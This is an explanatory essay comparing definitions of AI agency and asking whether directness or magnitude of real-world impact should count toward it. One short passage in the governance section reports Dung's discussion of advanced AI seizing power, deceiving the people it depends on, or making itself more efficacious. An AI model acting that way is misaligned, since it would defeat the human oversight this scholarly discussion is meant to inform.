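# Whether the magnitude of real-world impact belongs in the definition of agency

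## Agency, impact and adaptation

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, and agency is the property that makes something an agent. Researchers disagree about what agency consists of, but most mention goals, some independence from human direction, and an ability to affect the world. Some have recently gone further and measured a system's agency by the size or directness of its effects, which critics say confuses agency with power.

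The word "agent" leaves room for both views because it can be defined by what something causes or by how it chooses. Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, lists older uses from other sciences: a chemical agent is a substance that can cause a reaction, while an economic agent is an entity that makes decisions. Computer scientists have borrowed from both uses.

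A trading program and a Go program show how these uses differ. The trading program buys and sells shares by rules that its programmers wrote, and the rules stay the same whatever its orders do to the market. A fault in such a program can lose a firm hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. A Go program like Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned from professionals' games and from games against itself until it played better than any human, changes only the position on the board. The trading program is more of an agent if agency is judged by effects, but the Go program probably is if agency is judged by how a system arrives at its behaviour. The choice matters in practice because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want developers and policymakers to use graded measures of agency when they decide how closely to supervise a system.

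### What the textbook definitions require

Russell and Norvig give the best-known definition in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Actuators may be motors or hands, but also the commands software uses to write a file or display characters on a screen. They offer the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and do not claim that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They remark that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when given "2 + 2", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

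Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, thought this too broad, because if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then every program is an agent. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts so as to affect what it will sense later. A thermostat meets this definition. A payroll program does not, because its output does not normally alter its later input and because it runs once and then stops until it is called again. The definition does not consider the size of the effects, so a household thermostat is an agent and a large employer's payroll program is not, even though the payroll program moves more money in an afternoon than the thermostat will affect in its lifetime.

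In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge defines an agent as a computer system that is situated in some environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. By "autonomously" he means without the intervention of humans or other systems. His examples range from xbiff, a small utility that changes an icon when new e-mail arrives, to the control systems of nuclear reactors. He distinguishes the reactor controller from a thermostat by its much richer decision structure, without appealing to the consequences of a mistake.

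All three definitions mention acting on an environment, but none specifies how large the effect must be. A definition by Brustoloni, quoted by Franklin and Graesser, comes closest to restricting this by requiring agents to act "in the real world". That requirement excludes all software because of where its effects occur, not their size, so a robot that moves a pebble would qualify.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions of agency from computer science and find that each includes some causal effect on the environment. They conclude that an entity unable to influence an environment is not an agent, which is a fair reading of the tradition. They then treat variation in causal impact as variation in agency. These definitions do not include that step, so it needs a separate argument.

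### Thresholds and degrees

The step is easy to miss because a definition of agency can be one of two kinds. A yes-or-no definition sets conditions that sort systems into agents and non-agents, so it cannot rank two systems that both meet them. A definition by degrees has to specify what a stronger agent has more of. It makes sense to ask whether the trading program is more of an agent than the Go program only under a definition by degrees.

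A category can require a property without having more of that property make something a better example of the category. A lamp has to give light, but a bright lamp is no more of a lamp than a dim one. With wealth, more of the money that makes someone wealthy also makes them wealthier. Much of the dispute over impact is about which of these patterns agency follows. Franklin and Graesser allow for degrees of agency, with humans at the high end and a thermostat at the low end. They base the difference on the number of drives, senses and possible actions, and on how sophisticated the control structure is, but not on how large an effect the actions have. They mention the effectiveness of actions only afterwards, as one of several ways to sort agents into kinds, so their account is closer to treating the size of effects like a lamp's brightness.

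The two kinds of definition can also be combined. Bent requires a system to have a measurable effect on its environment, goal-directed behaviour, and some continuing record of the environment's state. She then grades the systems that meet these minimum requirements on five dimensions, and prefers to call what she grades "agenticness" to avoid the moral and social associations of "agency". Her dimension for interaction with the environment runs from a fixed repertoire of actions to novel combinations of actions and tools. It measures how skilfully a system acts, and a skilful action may have only a small effect.

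Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a system with an agency profile, which lists separate scores without combining them into one number. Their four dimensions are autonomy, goal complexity, generality (the breadth of tasks a system can handle) and efficacy (its ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it). The trading program can score higher on one dimension and the Go program on another, without either ranking higher overall. This makes the opening question less pressing, but someone still has to decide whether efficacy belongs in a profile of agency or in a separate record of what the system can affect.

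### Four meanings of "impact"

People who argue about impact may mean any of four things by it, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

Directness is whether anyone has to act on a system's output before it affects the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them. The trade and the sum may be the same, but the first adviser needs a person to carry the trade out. Directness is easily confused with autonomy, which is whether the system settles on an output without anyone steering it. A program could work unsupervised for a week on a report that a manager then ignores, while a remote-controlled crane moves loads directly under an operator's constant control. The literature tends to conflate the two. Bent, for example, treats "directness of impact" in a 2023 list by Chan and colleagues as a counterpart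 of "independent execution" in a list by Shavit and colleagues from the same year.

Magnitude is how large, widespread, lasting or consequential a system's effects are. It can be measured on an absolute or a relative scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a system's causal impact within its own environment, from localized and temporary changes to nearly full control. On a relative scale like this, a system could score high by dominating a very small environment.

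Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider the importance of the setting when they score efficacy. They give an environment more weight when what happens there affects human life and well-being, and they distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and those in which people must carry out what the system proposes. AlphaGo therefore gets a low efficacy score despite its mastery of Go. Russell and Norvig write that what matters is how complicated the relation is between the agent's behaviour, what it perceives, and the measure of its success, rather than whether the environment is "real" or "artificial". A robot that accepts or rejects parts on a conveyor belt under constant lighting has an easy problem in a real environment, while a program that picks news stories for readers on the Internet has a hard one in an artificial environment. Russell and Norvig are discussing what makes an agent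 difficult to design, so this does not refute Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, but it does show that a setting's importance to people can vary independently of its difficulty for the system.

Last, a definition of agency that includes impact could count either actual or possible effects. If agency depended on actual effects, a trading program that ran without incident for three years and then ruined its owner one morning would have risen sharply in agency that morning, though its code had not changed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this result by judging impact in advance, according to what one should expect a system of that kind to be able to do. Russell and Norvig treat rationality similarly. In their example, a pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner is unlucky rather than irrational, because rationality depends on expected results.

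Possible effects can also be measured. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use empowerment, an information-theoretic quantity for how much difference a system's choice of action can make to what it later observes. If each of four actions always leads to its own distinguishable observation, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four lead to the same observation, it is zero. Empowerment is two bits whether the four outcomes are positions in a maze or states of a national currency, so it measures a kind of influence but not the stakes.

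### Responsive and adaptive systems

The programs in the opening contrast also differ in how they acquire their behaviour. The standard example is the thermostat, which Wooldridge describes as following two rules: if the room is too cold, switch the heating on; if the temperature is all right, switch it off. The thermostat is responsive because its output varies with its input, but its rules never change.

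*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule that leads from situations to actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A thermostat by itself is not an agent under this definition. The paper considers what would happen if someone altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat would register cold and keep sending its "on" signal as the room got colder, whereas a person at the same switch would soon turn it off.

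They illustrate the idea with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70; if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two chances swap, and a mouse that has become aware of the change, for instance through repeated trials, starts to choose left. A clockwork mouse that always turns right does as well as the real mouse before the change but badly after it. An observer who saw only the original set-up could not tell the two mice apart. The test depends on what a system would do under altered conditions, so the size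 of the cheese is irrelevant.

Behaviour can look purposeful and still fail this test. Russell and Norvig describe the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check it, and comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she will repeat this dozens of times without revising her plan.

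Some definitions of agency don't require adaptation. Franklin and Graesser list reactivity among the properties that every agent has, but treat learning as optional. The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* counts a thermostat as an agent with built-in preferences. The disagreement over whether a thermostat is an agent is therefore separate from the question of impact. Connecting the thermostat to a blast furnace would greatly increase its effects without changing either side's reasons.

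The adaptive test also complicates the example of Go. Kenton and colleagues point out that a policy learned by trial and error is generally fixed once training ends, and will not adjust if its actions start to have different effects. By their definition, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not. Similarly, they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the altered heater. The trading program should be treated the same way, since its analysts would rewrite its rules after a disaster. Both programs therefore belong to adaptive systems if their makers are included, though a finished Go program on its own may be as non-adaptive as a trading rule. The remaining difference is that an automatic process found the Go program's policy and would find another if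 the game changed, whereas a person would have to revise the trading program.

### Impact and harm

Impact covers changes for good and for ill. It differs from harm potential, the damage a system could do for whatever reason, although the two often rise together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a clear link between efficacy and risk, and they read their efficacy levels as levels of "potential impact and hence associated risk". That inference needs further premises, because a powerful system's danger also depends on how likely it is to go wrong, whether anyone can reverse what it does, and what would have happened without it. A protective relay, which disconnects a faulty power line, has a large effect whenever it operates, but mostly the effect is to prevent damage. Conversely, a chatbot that only produces text can still do serious harm, for example by telling a patient to take a fatal dose.

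A collapsing dam causes harm without being an agent, so evidence that a system is dangerous is not by itself evidence that it is an agent. A system that scores low on agency may still be dangerous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves call efficacy only a "loose proxy" for an agent's causal power in the domains that matter.

### Three positions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat impact as part of agency, so that if two systems are otherwise alike, the one with greater effects is more of an agent. The opposing view is that agency depends only on how a system produces its behaviour. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) comes close to this view with a definition that includes goals, memory, an interface to the environment and the generation of courses of action, but not the size of their effects. An intermediate view, which fits Franklin and Graesser's test, is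 that a system must have some influence on its environment to be an agent, but that having more influence does not make it more of one.

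## The case for counting impact as part of agency

Four recent accounts treat impact as part of agency, but they define impact differently. The most cautious account concerns whether a system acts without a person in between. The boldest equates agency with impact and holds that even dice can have agency.

### Acting without a human in the loop

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to help people anticipate the harms of new machine-learning systems. They chose the word "agency" to oppose the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They do not try to separate agents from non-agents. Instead they list four characteristics and propose that a system has more agency the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

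- Underspecification is how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world with no human in the loop, meaning nobody who has to approve them or carry them out.
- Goal-directedness is how far it behaves as if someone had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

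Directness in this sense does not depend on the size of the impact. A program that deletes a duplicate photograph without asking acts as directly as one that empties a bank account without asking.

Chan and colleagues' main example also leaves out the size of the impact. A researcher using a search engine for a literature review types the queries, opens and reads the papers, follows up their references and writes everything down. WebGPT, a language model that can browse the web, could do part of this in response to a single request. Chan and colleagues count it as more agentic than the search engine for the same task because the researcher performs fewer steps and leaves more choices to the system, even if the finished review has no more impact on the world.

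Chan and colleagues also compare their list with principal-agent theory, which studies how one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) with different incentives and information. The agent acts on the principal's behalf, often over a long period and without detailed instructions. They match acting on the principal's behalf with directness of impact. An estate agent acts for the owner just as directly when selling an inexpensive house as when selling an expensive one.

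Chan and colleagues make one remark that does not fit their definition of agency. They write that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they work strictly inside the factory and affect only the intended outcome, such as the product. Yet a welding robot acts on car bodies with nobody in between, so its impact is as direct as a system's can be. The robots might lack agency for another reason, since engineers usually program their movements in detail and leave little underspecified. But the reason Chan and colleagues give is the limited scope of the robots' effects, and scope is part of magnitude.

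Chan and colleagues may care more that the factory robot produces an "intended outcome" than that it is confined to a factory. If "agency" is meant to mark the point where developers lose control, the word doesn't apply to a robot that does only what its owners intended. Another of their examples supports this reading. They think a program trained to predict what users like would gain agency if it learned to shift users' interests instead of predicting better. In both cases, they seem to judge agency by whether the effects are unintended, not by how large they are. On this view, a plant's robots may help build hundreds of thousands of cars a year and still have no agency.

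### The human's place in the control loop

In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (*Philosophical Quarterly*, 2025), Dung adopts Chan and colleagues' concept of directness but calls it efficacy. It is one of his five dimensions of agency, along with goal-directedness, autonomy, planning and intentionality. Dung uses "intentionality" to mean acting for reasons, which in its full form includes being able to reflect on those reasons and endorse or reject them.

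He grades efficacy mainly by what humans still have to do. A system has no efficacy if it only presents information to a person who then acts on it. It has low efficacy if it controls something itself while a person is "on the loop", supervising, correcting and helping. It has high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world to achieve its goals, without human assistance or monitoring. A language model that only produces text therefore has no efficacy, while a program that plays a video game has a little because it acts on an environment, though only a virtual one.

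These levels do not depend on the size of the effect. A robot vacuum cleaner left alone in an empty flat would seem to have high efficacy, while a program that trades billions under a risk manager's supervision would have low efficacy. Dung credits even bacteria with minimal efficacy, since they move and change their surroundings without human help. By his criteria, a bacterium has more efficacy than a chatbot that gives advice to millions of people.

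Dung also restricts when efficacy can count. A system that is not at least minimally goal-directed scores nothing on the other four dimensions and is not an agent. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he attributes a goal to a system when this helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. The system must also aim for certain states in many kinds of situation and try to maintain them when something disturbs it. A bacterium avoiding a harmful chemical and a chess program trying to capture a queen both pass this test. A table and a pocket calculator fail because neither keeps seeking a particular state.

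To illustrate the rule, Dung imagines a robot that picks its movements entirely at random. Nobody has to steer it and its movements change the room, so strictly speaking it is both autonomous and efficacious. He still says it has no agency, because its effects serve no systematic purpose and because he thinks real independence from outside control arguably requires having goals of one's own.

This rule keeps storms and collapsing dams from counting as agents, which answers the most obvious objection to counting impact. Dung counts the power to affect the world toward agency only in something that already pursues a goal. But even a simple system can meet that condition. A trading program that restores a portfolio to fixed proportions whenever prices shift would probably qualify, even if its rules never changed. Its fixed rules would not reduce its efficacy, but it would rate lower on autonomy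 and goal-directedness, because Dung reserves high autonomy for systems that learn and high goal-directedness for those that choose actions by working out the value of their likely outcomes.

Dung thinks "A has higher agency than B", taken literally, is true if A scores at least as high as B on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. He does not add the scores together, so the trading program and the Go program may have no overall ranking, as with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles. But if two systems match on everything except efficacy, the one that can act without human help is more of an agent, which is enough to make directness part of agency.

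### Control and setting in one score

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use the word efficacy, but they grade how much a system can change as well as whether it needs a person to make the change. Their score combines the system's control over its environment with the kind of environment.

They distinguish four grades of control. A system may only observe. If its control is constrained, its effects are local and temporary. Intermediate control allows lasting changes to several parts of the environment, sometimes producing a new stable state that would not otherwise have come about. Comprehensive control comes close to full command. Environments are of three kinds. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated one, the system reaches the real world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical one, it handles tangible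 objects itself, and nobody can simply undo the results. The combinations give these levels:

| Environment | No control (observes only) | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Apart from the column of zeros, each level equals the grade of control, numbered from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive), plus the type of environment, numbered from 1 (simulated) to 3 (physical), minus one. A step up in control therefore raises the level as much as a step up in environment. Constrained control of a physical environment is rated E.3, the same as comprehensive control of a simulated one. Only comprehensive control of a physical environment reaches E.5, for which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples include controllers of critical infrastructure.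 They offer the matrix as a first guide, accept that its weights may need adjusting, and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added as dimensions.

Their 2025 preprint applies all four of their dimensions to four systems, with each scale running from 0 to 5:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
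| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets E.1 because it can affect only the outcome of games, not their rules. ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 because it can influence what people think and decide but cannot act online or in the physical world by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets E.3 because it could operate a browser and send commands to other programs, though it still worked mostly through people. A Waymo self-driving car gets E.4 because it changes the flow of traffic and can affect passengers and other road users irreversibly.

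Some of these scores depend heavily on how one describes the system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that AlphaGo has complete mastery of its domain, but they classify its control as constrained because the rules of Go limit what it can do. Another assessor could reasonably judge control by how reliably a system achieves the intended result, and so call AlphaGo's control comprehensive. That would raise it two levels to E.3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

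Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rank systems differently from Dung, although both accounts call the dimension "efficacy". They place a chatbot above a game-playing program, while Dung gives the game-playing program low efficacy and the chatbot none. Dung asks whether the system acts for itself, and AlphaGo chooses its own moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give more credit for affecting the real world, even through other people, than for acting directly in a simulated one.

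Kasirzadeh and Gabriel bring human values into their score by giving extra weight to environments that affect well-being, social structures or the pursuit of meaningful goals. If two programs had the same design and degree of control, but one managed a hospital's drug supplies and the other a stock of virtual swords, the hospital program would have more efficacy, and so more agency, because people care more about what it controls.

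The matrix captures this only roughly, because it records the type of environment and not its importance. A machine that sorts buttons works in a physical environment and gets at least E.3. A chatbot that advises a finance minister has constrained influence in a mediated environment and gets E.2, although far more may depend on its advice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call such scores heuristics and recommend a closer look at each sector.

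Software that acts directly on real affairs, such as an AI adviser that executes its own trades, also fits none of the three types of environment well. It doesn't work in a simulation, need anybody to carry out its decisions, or handle physical objects. The matrix doesn't account for the number of people affected either, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that putting agents into services with hundreds of millions of users produces "dramatic spikes in efficacy". Their idea of efficacy thus includes aspects of magnitude that their scale doesn't measure.

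*Nature* published a later version, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, in August 2026. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library, an online collection of governance research, keeps agentic profiles and the same four dimensions. Efficacy is therefore still part of agency in this framework.

### Agency as impact

In a 2024 article in *AI and Society*, Soltanzadeh defines agents as entities that have an impact, and treats degrees of impact as degrees of agency. He opposes what he calls the capacity-based approach, which bases agency on an entity's internal ability to reason, form intentions or pursue goals.

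Soltanzadeh objects that such abilities do not determine what happens when people work with machines. A hospital may put a doctor in charge of a diagnostic system because the doctor can reason and judge. But the doctor can also get tired, lose skills that the machine has taken over, or trust its output over her own observations. Researchers have documented the last of these and call it automation bias. Any of the three may decide the outcome, so he concludes that we should look at who or what actually influenced it.

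Since everything affects something, Soltanzadeh needs a way to limit which impacts count. He imagines a small asteroid that strikes a planet outside the Milky Way. He does not consider the asteroid an agent, despite its impact, because the collision plays no role in any human activity. He also imagines an alien hermit on a remote planet who spends all its time contemplating its existence. A capacity theorist could call the hermit an agent because of its mental abilities, but Soltanzadeh does not, because the hermit influences nobody who could attribute agency to it. He does count a die as an agent when someone throws it to decide what to wear or where to go.

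He accepts that this makes agency depend on a human point of view. But he denies that people can attribute agency to anything they like, because something qualifies only if it plays a real part in their decisions or actions, and they don't choose whether it does.

The sociologist Bruno Latour had already defined agents without mentioning minds or goals. In the passage Soltanzadeh quotes, agents are entities that "make some difference to the state of affairs", and anything that makes no difference is not an agent. Read literally, this definition would include the asteroid, which makes a difference to the planet. The definition also sets only a minimum and gives no reason to call something that makes a bigger difference more of an agent. Soltanzadeh adds the restriction to effects that people experience and the idea that agency comes in degrees.

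They also disagree about what has agency. Soltanzadeh reads Latour as one of several thinkers who attribute agency only to combinations of people and technology, never to their individual members. He objects that every combination belongs to a larger one. If a radar set and its operator are an agent only together, the same reasoning would transfer their agency to the military unit, then to the whole army, and then to its allies. He prefers to allow agents at every level. In his view, the radar set is an agent because it affects what the operator believes, the set and operator together are an agent because they affect the commander, and the unit is an agent because it shoots down missiles.

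Soltanzadeh's simplest example of degrees of agency is a group of tourists planning a route. One of them is rather authoritarian and usually persuades the others to follow, so this person has more impact on the group's decisions and more agency. Here everyone influences the group in the same way, by suggesting routes. In a hospital or an army, people and machines have different kinds of influence, and Soltanzadeh distinguishes six channels: setting goals, sensing, evaluating information, acting, designing equipment, and regulating its use. People have traditionally regarded goal-setting as the most influential, which is why a commander who orders a soldier to fire seems to have more agency than the soldier or the weapon. Soltanzadeh thinks AI can change this ranking. If a doctor follows whatever a diagnostic system recommends, the system has more agency than the doctor.

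This verdict is almost the reverse of Dung's. Dung holds that a diagnostic system that only informs a doctor has no efficacy, because a human makes every change to the world. Soltanzadeh thinks the doctor's habit of obeying the system gives it more agency, because he counts how much influence a system has, whether or not that influence is direct. An argument for requiring directness therefore does not necessarily support his position and may count against it.

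Soltanzadeh also counts actual influence, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel estimate in advance what a system could do. On his view, an ultrasound machine is not an agent in a consultation where the doctor ignores the scan. Relying on actual influence makes his scale hard to apply before a system is in use. Influence is also hard to compare across channels, such as when a regulator bans a device and when a sensor misses a tumour. He acknowledges that the order of the channels varies with context, and he proposes no common unit.

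He wants a concept of agency that explains how people and machines interact and gives technology governance a foundation, and he judges it by how well it does both. Because he is not trying to describe what people already mean by the word, the fact that his concept counts a die as an agent does not by itself refute him. His examples show that a component without goals can shape a decision more than the person officially in charge. But someone could accept this and call it influence, so he still needs a reason for using the word "agency".

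### What usage supports

Defenders argue partly from usage, saying that people already count impact as part of agency. Chan and colleagues begin with the colloquial sense of agency, the ability to take actions or affect outcomes. Dung considers it a merit of his account that it fits established usage, and notes that earlier researchers have connected each of his dimensions with agency. When researchers and the general public use the word differently, he tends to follow the researchers, because people readily attribute mental states to machines based on superficial features such as appearance.

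Professional bodies and companies also often reserve the word "agent" for systems that act. According to IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence*, a Governance Institute of Australia white paper for company boards distinguishes generative AI, whose output a human reviews, from agentic AI, which acts on its output directly, for instance by transacting with customers. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that IBM and OpenAI do not count chatbots as agents, though the consultancy McKinsey seems to regard them as rudimentary ones.

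Where usage does distinguish agentic systems from others, it supports counting only the directness of their impact. A customer-service program that issues refunds by itself is agentic in the Governance Institute's sense, and it remains equally agentic if the refunds increase from ten dollars to ten thousand.

The everyday sense of "affecting outcomes" concerns a person's share in a decision, so it supports counting magnitude less than it may seem to. It sounds natural to say that Soltanzadeh's authoritarian tourist has more agency than the companions who give in, because the tourist has a larger share in the decision, however important the decision is. One of four friends can dominate the choice of a café as thoroughly as one of four ministers can dominate a national budget. If agency followed the importance of the outcome, the most passive minister might have more of it than the bossiest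 friend, and few people would naturally say so.

### What tools add to a language model

Another argument starts from the fact that a language model can do more once developers connect it to other software. A model that could only write about booking a flight can then book one. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* says that early chatbots could hold a conversation but not perform actions themselves, and that removing this limit made possible autonomous AI and, potentially, "AI with agency". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise observe that the profile of a single underlying model may vary greatly with its tools and environment.

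This is a good argument for including some connection to the world, because it explains why many people began to speak of agents when models acquired tools. But the published profiles are weaker evidence than they look. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on efficacy, autonomy and goal complexity. The two are different models, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the rise in goal complexity to stronger reasoning. Isolating the effect of tools would require comparing the same model with and without them.

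Tools also do more than increase a model's effects. A search tool changes almost nothing in the world, but it lets a model find out that its first guess was wrong and try something else. Similarly, in Chan and colleagues' example, WebGPT is more agentic than a search engine because it carries out more of the research, which it does by reading pages. So a model with tools seems to be more of an agent partly because it can respond to the results of its own actions.

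*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a medical review, includes this in its definition. It calls a system agentic if it pursues an explicit goal through repeated interaction with its environment, keeping track of the context, choosing tools or actions, evaluating the results and adapting what it does next. Under this definition, using external tools is not enough. A hospital program that sends every scan to a measuring tool and prints the answer would not qualify, because it never has to decide anything.

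The argument from tools thus supports counting directness and feedback from the environment as part of agency, but it gives little support to counting magnitude. Suppose a bank lets a model make payments of up to a hundred pounds and later raises the limit to a million. Gaining access to payments changed the model from something that only advises into something that acts. Raising the limit made its mistakes more expensive, but the model still works the same way and can do the same kind of thing.

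### An agent that can affect nothing

Defenders of impact can also argue that it would be strange to call something an agent if it could do nothing. A program might receive data from a thousand sensors and form elaborate plans, but have no output through which to act on them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rule that an agent must be able to influence an environment would exclude this program. They do not keep to the rule strictly, though, since the lowest grade on their scale of control describes an "AI agent" that can only observe.

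Dung does not accept the rule. He holds that only goal-directedness is necessary for agency. He counts people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, as agents, but says they have less agency because they lack efficacy. So the two accounts that treat efficacy as a dimension of agency disagree about whether an agent must have it.

Soltanzadeh's hermit differs from the sealed-off program. Nothing in the story prevents the hermit from picking up a stone or leaving its dwelling, but it has no effect on human beings. One can find the program strange and still regard the hermit as an agent, so intuitions about the program do not support Soltanzadeh's stricter requirement.

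Even if the sealed-off program is not an agent, this shows only that an agent must be able to have some effect. Giving the program control of a single indicator light would remove the oddity of calling it an agent as completely as giving it control of a dam. The argument therefore sets only a minimum, as with the lamp that must give some light. The claim that more impact makes something more of an agent needs a different argument.

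### Usefulness for governance

The argument that does support including magnitude is about what developers and regulators need to know. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use each dimension of agency to inform a different decision. Autonomy indicates how continuously someone should monitor a system. Goal complexity indicates how hard it will be to check that the system is doing what people want, and generality indicates whether rules for a single sector are enough. Efficacy indicates how much risk the system poses and therefore how strong its safeguards should be. A system confined to a simulation may need only basic controls, while robots, self-driving cars and infrastructure controllers need thorough safety measures and impact assessments. They warn that without a measure of efficacy, regulators may burden systems that can do little or neglect systems that can do a great deal.

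A regulator has good reason to inspect a program that manages a city's water before one that waters a garden, even if both act without human approval, because the first has a larger effect. A measure of directness alone would treat them alike.

Directness matters to overseers for a different reason, which Dung explains in discussing whether advanced AI might one day seize power from humanity. If a system depends on people to carry out its plans, they can stop helping once they notice that it is working against them. They don't have that opportunity when a system acts directly. Dung adds that low efficacy does not guarantee safety, because people may use such a system to harm others, the system may deceive the people it depends on, or it may find ways to become more efficacious. The Governance Institute's advice, which also concerns directness, tells boards to treat deploying an AI agent as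 a decision to delegate, giving every agent an accountable owner and defining what it may and may not do.

Chan and colleagues argue more generally for using the word "agency" about machines. They think that people who rule out machine agency by definition will fail to notice when they are handing decisions over to machines. They insist that calling a system an agent does not excuse its makers, just as an employer can be liable for negligently hiring someone who goes on to cause harm. Their argument gives a reason to talk about agency in AI systems, and in particular to notice where humans are no longer involved in decisions, but it does not require counting a system with larger effects as more of an agent.

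The practical argument for magnitude also does not show that magnitude is part of agency. *Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) proposes autonomy, decision-making complexity, adaptability and "impact potential" as attributes to guide regulation and human oversight. It presents them as practical proxies for broader principles such as ethical grounding, so an overseer can use impact potential without deciding whether it makes a system more of an agent.

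Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can answer that they designed their framework for governance, and that a profile that left out a system's power would be a poor guide to supervising it. They report efficacy as a separate score, so including it does not hide how a system performs on the other dimensions. But because the score is separate, an overseer would learn just as much if it were listed under impact instead of agency. Their argument mostly supports measuring magnitude, and counting it as part of agency needs some further justification.

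## The case for leaving impact out

Other researchers define or grade agency without measuring how much a system changes the world. Kenton and colleagues define it by whether behaviour depends in a particular way on its consequences, while a group at OpenAI grades how well a system handles difficult goals and unfamiliar situations. Critics of including impact in the definition can use either account as an alternative. They also have three arguments that including impact makes a definition worse.

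### The adaptation test, step by step

Kenton and colleagues start from the idea that an agent chooses an action because it expects the action to bring about an outcome it wants. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may block a pipe perfectly, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would run past it. So they judge a system by what it would do if the world worked differently, and ignore how well it achieves a result.

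To turn this into an experiment, they distinguish single events from the mechanisms behind them. Whether the heater runs tonight is an event. How the heater responds to the thermostat's signal, night after night, is a mechanism, and so is the thermostat's own rule for sending the signal. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat only briefly, but their general procedure would apply to it like this:

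1. Choose the variables, here the thermostat's signal, the heater's output and the room's temperature. The experimenter must be able to measure and set each one, and to alter the mechanism behind it.
2. Alter one mechanism and leave the others alone. Rewire the heater so that the "on" signal cools the room.
3. Keep the new arrangement in place for many days, so that anything able to learn from experience has time to do so. Then check whether the thermostat's rule has changed.
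4. If it has, disconnect the signal from the heater and repeat the experiment. A rule that had changed for the sake of its effects should now stop responding, because the signal no longer makes any difference.

An ordinary thermostat fails at step 3 because it keeps sending "on" even when the heater cools the room. Step 4 is for systems whose rules change for some other reason. A cheap thermostat might switch at a different temperature after a cold week because a metal part had stiffened. The same change would happen with its wires cut, so it would not count as adaptation.

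A similar check shows what a system wants for its own sake. The mouse on the icy floor adjusts its choice to how slippery the ice is, but only because its position decides whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese, the mouse stops adjusting. Kenton and colleagues conclude from this that the mouse cares about the cheese and not about where it stands.

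The procedure is less reliable with imperfect agents. Kenton and colleagues prove that it identifies agents correctly only under several assumptions, including that every agent responds to each change in the best way available. A person too tired to notice that the heater was now cooling the room would look like a thermostat until they noticed.

### Whether the designer's adaptation counts

A thermostat that fails the test on its own can still pass when it is considered together with its designers. If the waiting time in step 3 is long enough for the manufacturer to hear of the change and sell a new model, the rule does change. The combined system also passes step 4, since designers who knew that the signal did nothing would have no reason to prefer one rule to another.

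Kenton and colleagues think that people looking for goal-directed behaviour should often consider a system together with the process that created it, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. But this makes the test very easy to pass. Even a concrete dam, considered together with its engineers, would pass, because they would have built it higher on a larger river.

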